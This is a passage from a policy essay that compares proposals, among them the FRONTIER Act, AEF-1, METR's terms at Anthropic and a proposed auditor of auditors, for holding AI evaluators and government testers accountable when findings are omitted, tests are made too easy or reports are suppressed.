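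The bill deals fairly well with the risk that an evaluator drops a finding from its report. A senior member of the IVO must certify that each report omits nothing material, and the IVO may not knowingly leave out a material fact. It must send the report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer gets no official chance to soften it first, though the bill doesn't stop the IVO and the developer from discussing drafts. The IVO must keep its supporting material for five years. The Under Secretary can read that material and order another assessment to reproduce a result.

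However, someone has to suspect that a finding is missing. The bill lets members of the public report safety incidents, but it doesn't give them a way to complain about an IVO's report. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, so an IVO could argue that a model that helps with thousands of small hospital break-ins falls outside its remit.

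The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence of an IVO that broke its obligations, but the bill's fines of up to $1 million a day would apply only to developers. IVOs would also be immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm from models they had assessed, unless someone proved by "clear and convincing evidence" that wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. A hospital that lost only money, for example, couldn't recover it from the IVO.

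Under a further rule, the Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models that the IVO verified turn out to be too dangerous, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This counteracts some of the usual pressure on IVOs to be lenient, although the failure may become apparent only after an attack.

The bill does less to prevent easy tests. An IVO must submit its benchmarks and methods when it applies for a licence, and its licence can also be revoked if it strays far from them. But each developer chooses its own IVO, and two IVOs could hold licences for quite different methods. The bill also defines acceptable risk as a level that the model's expected benefits outweigh, so a lenient IVO could defend its verdict by assuming larger benefits. The Under Secretary could narrow the differences between IVOs by setting minimum requirements for every assessment.

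The bill would make it harder for officials to hide a bad result, as they may have done when they halted CAISI's reports. It would require the developer to publish a redacted copy of each report within 30 days and send one to any state attorney general who has asked for them. Someone in the White House who wanted to hide the hospital finding would have to contend with attorneys general in several states, some from the other party.

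Some states already have their own laws. Kalkar and colleagues list a California law of September 2026 that lets the state recognise qualified IVOs but doesn't require developers to use them, a Connecticut pilot with up to five IVOs, and an Illinois law that requires annual audits from 2028. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own audit requirements for catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

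### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Developers that can choose their evaluators can avoid strict ones. Kalkar and colleagues compare this to the market for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that didn't get a top rating from one agency could try another. A regulator that reads only the finished reports may not notice that the strictest evaluators have lost their customers.

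The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers and assign an auditor to each audit. Its staff would oversee the auditing firms directly. Recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, and the proposal is partly meant to preserve expert oversight despite greater political control.

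Having a neutral clearinghouse assign audits would remove one motive for setting easy tests, because an auditor couldn't win more work by favouring a developer. The clearinghouse would also see audits of several companies, helping it notice unequal token budgets. But the fees are opt-in, so a developer that expected a harsh audit could stay out, leaving the clearinghouse no audit of it to assign.

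Kalkar and colleagues would make the payments compulsory. Their fund would collect fees from developers, choose the evaluators and pay them for completing agreed stages of work, whatever the result. A company could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but couldn't pick a replacement. The fund would also set money aside for repeating tests, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto its use. A similar combination of central payment and rechecking reduced false reports by pollution auditors in Gujarat.

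### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the White House released an accord with some of the largest AI companies. It calls for them to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to check that the controls work. An independent committee of each company's board would oversee the findings and the company's response.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, pointed out that the accord doesn't specify what counts as independence, who is qualified to assess a company, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore both comply with the accord even if one's assessment was much less rigorous. Desai also worried that a developer could hire the firm that had helped to design its controls. Schellman sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these points undefined.

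If an assessor dropped the hospital finding, the board committee could ask why, but only if it knew about the finding, and it might prefer not to ask. Even a compulsory scheme can fail if it does not define the assessor's job properly. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

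### AEF-1 and its critics

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has tried to define independence in a standard called AEF-1. The standard requires that the developer did not exercise "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator, and that evaluators disclose conflicts of interest. A checklist includes specific questions, such as whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

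The most detailed criticism comes from Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. After his first post on the forum's ties to the AI industry, people involved in the project replied by pointing him to AEF-1, and he then wrote the second post about the standard. His main objections are these:

- **Recent employment.** The checklist asks about simultaneous employment, so an evaluator who left the developer last month can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.
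- **Job offers.** An evaluator can be negotiating a job with the developer and still answer no.
- **Competitors.** The ban on control covers only the developer under assessment. OpenAI could control an evaluator of Anthropic's models without breaking that rule, though the evaluator would have to disclose any stake OpenAI held.
- **Future access.** An evaluator may go easy on a developer because it wants an invitation to test the next model. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't deal with this.
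- **Donors.** People who fund an evaluator can have stakes in AI companies that the evaluator doesn't disclose.

The objection about jobs applies to a real case. When METR, a non-profit evaluator, assessed Anthropic before the company went public, one of the evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic. METR still answered no to the question about simultaneous employment. But Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for this, so METR seems to have revealed the talks without being specifically asked. AEF-1's general rule on conflicts could easily cover job talks too. Its weakness is that evaluators decide for themselves what is relevant, so it works well only if they are candid.

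Bak-Coleman's example of a competitor is more doubtful. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a research company, in April 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. Nothing public shows that Anthropic controls Goodfire or still holds the stake. If Anthropic does either, the risk is that Goodfire will be too harsh on OpenAI.

An evaluator could easily improve its conflict-of-interest questions by asking staff about jobs, job offers and consulting work over the past four years, and it could publish the answers. The answers would show which testers had a reason to favour a company, which would help when a test may have been made too easy. They would do little to expose a finding left out of a report, because a list of interests doesn't show what the testers omitted.

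The forum wrote AEF-1 for outside evaluators, but government testers can also have conflicts of interest because of their former employers, their future careers and their need for continued access to developers' models. CAISI and AISI could therefore complete the same improved checklist.

### METR's right to publish at Anthropic

METR's arrangement with Anthropic addresses the company's power to suppress findings. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access to the company much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, although it can require narrow redactions.

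A government evaluator could copy these terms. Its agreement with each developer would list the kinds of detail the company may remove, such as instructions for an attack, and forbid the company from blocking a conclusion. Ministers and White House officials would have to accept the same limit, since CAISI's recent reports stopped because of officials, not a developer.

The terms would help METR publish the hospital finding over Anthropic's objections, but not if METR itself decided to drop it. A company can also remove a lot while calling its redactions narrow, and Liam Byrne has already complained about Anthropic's redactions. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by letting the Under Secretary read the original report and decide within 30 days whether a redaction went too far.

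Unequal terms can make a test easy even if nobody intends it. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and weaker rights to publish. OpenAI's agreements with its embedded assessors, which also include METR, let it ask for delays. If METR finds more problems at one company, readers need to know how much it was allowed to see at each. Kalkar and colleagues also criticised Anthropic's promise of "enough access to meaningfully evaluate risks" as vague.

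### Safeguards in the 2026 papers

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that inspects American accounting firms. The non-profit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties, and people to wait before moving between auditing and the industry in either direction. They propose standard contract terms to make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor.

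Auditors would state in each report how far readers can rely on it, using four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody can yet do this. The label would stop an official from presenting a limited test as a full clearance. Each finding would lapse when the facts behind it changed, such as after a model update.

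Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators file a plan with a separate oversight body before testing begins. If the plan listed ten tests and the report covered nine, the overseers could ask about the tenth. They might still miss a finding from an unplanned test. The proposal therefore requires evaluators to report the results of unplanned tests separately, though the overseers would need the full record to know whether any were missing.

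The overseers would check a random sample of reports, the most consequential ones, and any that drew a credible complaint. They could accept a report, require corrections or declare it materially deficient. An evaluator whose conclusion was unsupported would have to redo the analysis at its own expense, and one with serious or repeated failures would get no new work while the overseers reconsidered its status.

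Random checks alone would deter habitual offenders better than occasional ones. Suppose overseers rechecked one report in ten and every recheck exposed any omission. An evaluator that left a finding out of one report would have a 90% chance of escaping detection, while one that did so in ten reports would have a 35% chance (0.9^10). Complaints and checks on important reports therefore matter a lot for catching occasional omissions.

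The same paper proposes letting evaluators report "insufficient evidence" as a finding. Suppose a developer refused to share a version of its model without safeguards, and testers made little progress against the hospital network. They would report that they couldn't judge the model's ability, rather than that it was low. The developer would then gain nothing by withholding access. A timid evaluator could use this finding to avoid making a judgement, so it should have to say what evidence it asked for and what would settle the question. An independent arbitrator would decide disputes over access, and a panel of other evaluators would review disputes over findings.

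Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that AI companies should record each important decision and publish a summary naming the person responsible. Officials could classify a record's contents but not its existence. If evaluators followed this rule, the public would know that CAISI had tested a particular model and who had decided to withhold the result, even when the report itself had to stay secret.

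### How the designs answer the five questions

| Design | Who can detect the fault? | Who can complain? | Who can investigate with the raw results? | Who can order a correction? | Who can impose a consequence? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | As now, mainly CAISI's staff | As now | As now | As now | As now |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | CAISI, from IVOs' reports | No clear route for the public | Probably CAISI | Unclear | CAISI can revoke a licence |
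| FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary; state attorneys general, from their copies | Officials, about redactions | Under Secretary and US Attorney General | Under Secretary can order a new assessment | Under Secretary must revoke a licence for breaches |
| Clearinghouse | Clearinghouse, across many audits | Depends on its rules | Probably the clearinghouse | Depends on its rules | Probably the clearinghouse, through accreditation |
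| White House accord | Developer's board committee | Assessor, to the committee | Left to the developer | Left to the developer | Developer can hire someone else |
| AEF-1 | Readers, if the evaluator discloses a conflict | Anyone, in public | Mainly the evaluator itself | Mainly the evaluator itself | Readers can stop trusting the evaluator |
| METR's terms at Anthropic | METR's staff, and Anthropic's | Either, in public | METR | METR | Readers can stop trusting METR |
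| Brundage and colleagues | The auditor of auditors | Companies, about factual errors | Probably the auditor of auditors | Depends on its rules | The auditor of auditors can revoke accreditation |
| Kalkar and colleagues | Oversight body, by checking reports | Companies, and anyone with a credible complaint | Oversight body; a second panel for its case | Oversight body | Oversight body can stop new work or withdraw status |

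The system that Kalkar and colleagues describe has the most complete set of answers but is also the furthest from existing. It would need an oversight body, a fund, an arbitrator and certifiers of individual testers, most of them new. The FRONTIER Act comes next and is already a bill. Congress could improve it considerably by taking the choice of IVO away from developers and letting the public complain about a report.

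None of these designs sets up a regular outside check on CAISI's own tests. The same is true of the regulator that MPs have proposed in Britain. A legislature could extend the checks to its government's testers by having its auditors work with outside experts to recheck a random sample of the testers' reports each year.

### Objections to outside review

Developers might use appeals to delay bad news. Kalkar and colleagues note that leading companies release a new model about every two months, so even a ten-week dispute could end after the company has released a newer model. To limit such delays, the FRONTIER Act gives a developer 14 days to respond to a report and the IVO another seven to give its opinion, and neither step postpones publication. An emergency order to suspend a dangerous model would take effect when the developer received it, and any hearing would come later. Evaluators could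 likewise publish on time and attach the developer's objections.

A fair procedure would let a hospital challenge a reassuring finding on the same timetable as a developer challenging an alarming one, because deadlines alone wouldn't help someone who thinks a report is too mild. It would also need to reject weak complaints quickly, or opponents of AI could tie up testers as effectively as developers could.

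Every additional reviewer could also leak a secret, which is a serious risk when the records include a working attack or a developer's unreleased model. Kalkar and colleagues would give the full record only to the assessed company, the oversight body and, when they need it, regulators and courts. The second panel would see only the parts relevant to its dispute, and the public would get a statement of the result and its limits. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on the company's premises.

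The FRONTIER Act goes too far in protecting secrets. It exempts from freedom-of-information law the reports and supporting material that the Under Secretary receives, even where disclosure would do no harm. If the exemption covered records like the ones Protect Democracy asked for, a request for them might not even produce an index.

The people under review can also influence the reviewer. The Under Secretary would answer to the Commerce Secretary, an office whose past or future holders may have promoted the companies concerned. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that an oversight body outside government might be safer from political pressure and could pay better salaries. But such a body may still not be independent of industry. In Britain, UKAS was too lenient with the certifier of Grenfell's panels.

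KPMG hired staff from the American audit inspector that Brundage and colleagues want to imitate, and used leaked information to find out which of its audits the inspector would examine. It paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. Waiting periods before staff could join a firm they had inspected would have helped, and so would choosing the audits at the last moment. Giving several existing bodies the same report seems more useful to me than adding another reviewer on top, because an industry would find it harder to influence a federal regulator, a congressional auditor and a dozen state attorneys general than a single inspector.

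The shortage of experts is the hardest objection to answer. Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool of qualified evaluators as small and closely connected to the leading developers, with shared friends and similar ideas about risk. Contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing*, one of the proposals, include employees of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all evaluate AI models, so some future auditors helped write the rules they might work under. Their involvement doesn't make the rules bad, and people without their experience might have written worse ones.

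Strict waiting periods would exclude many of the people who know how to test these models. American heart associations use a milder rule for their treatment guidelines, under which a panel member with ties to a relevant company can join the discussion but can't vote on recommendations affected by those ties. Likewise, a former OpenAI engineer could help design a test of OpenAI's model, while someone else graded the answers and signed the report. Evaluators could also bring in specialists from other fields, such as hospital security staff, who may know little about language models but can tell whether an attack would have worked on their network.
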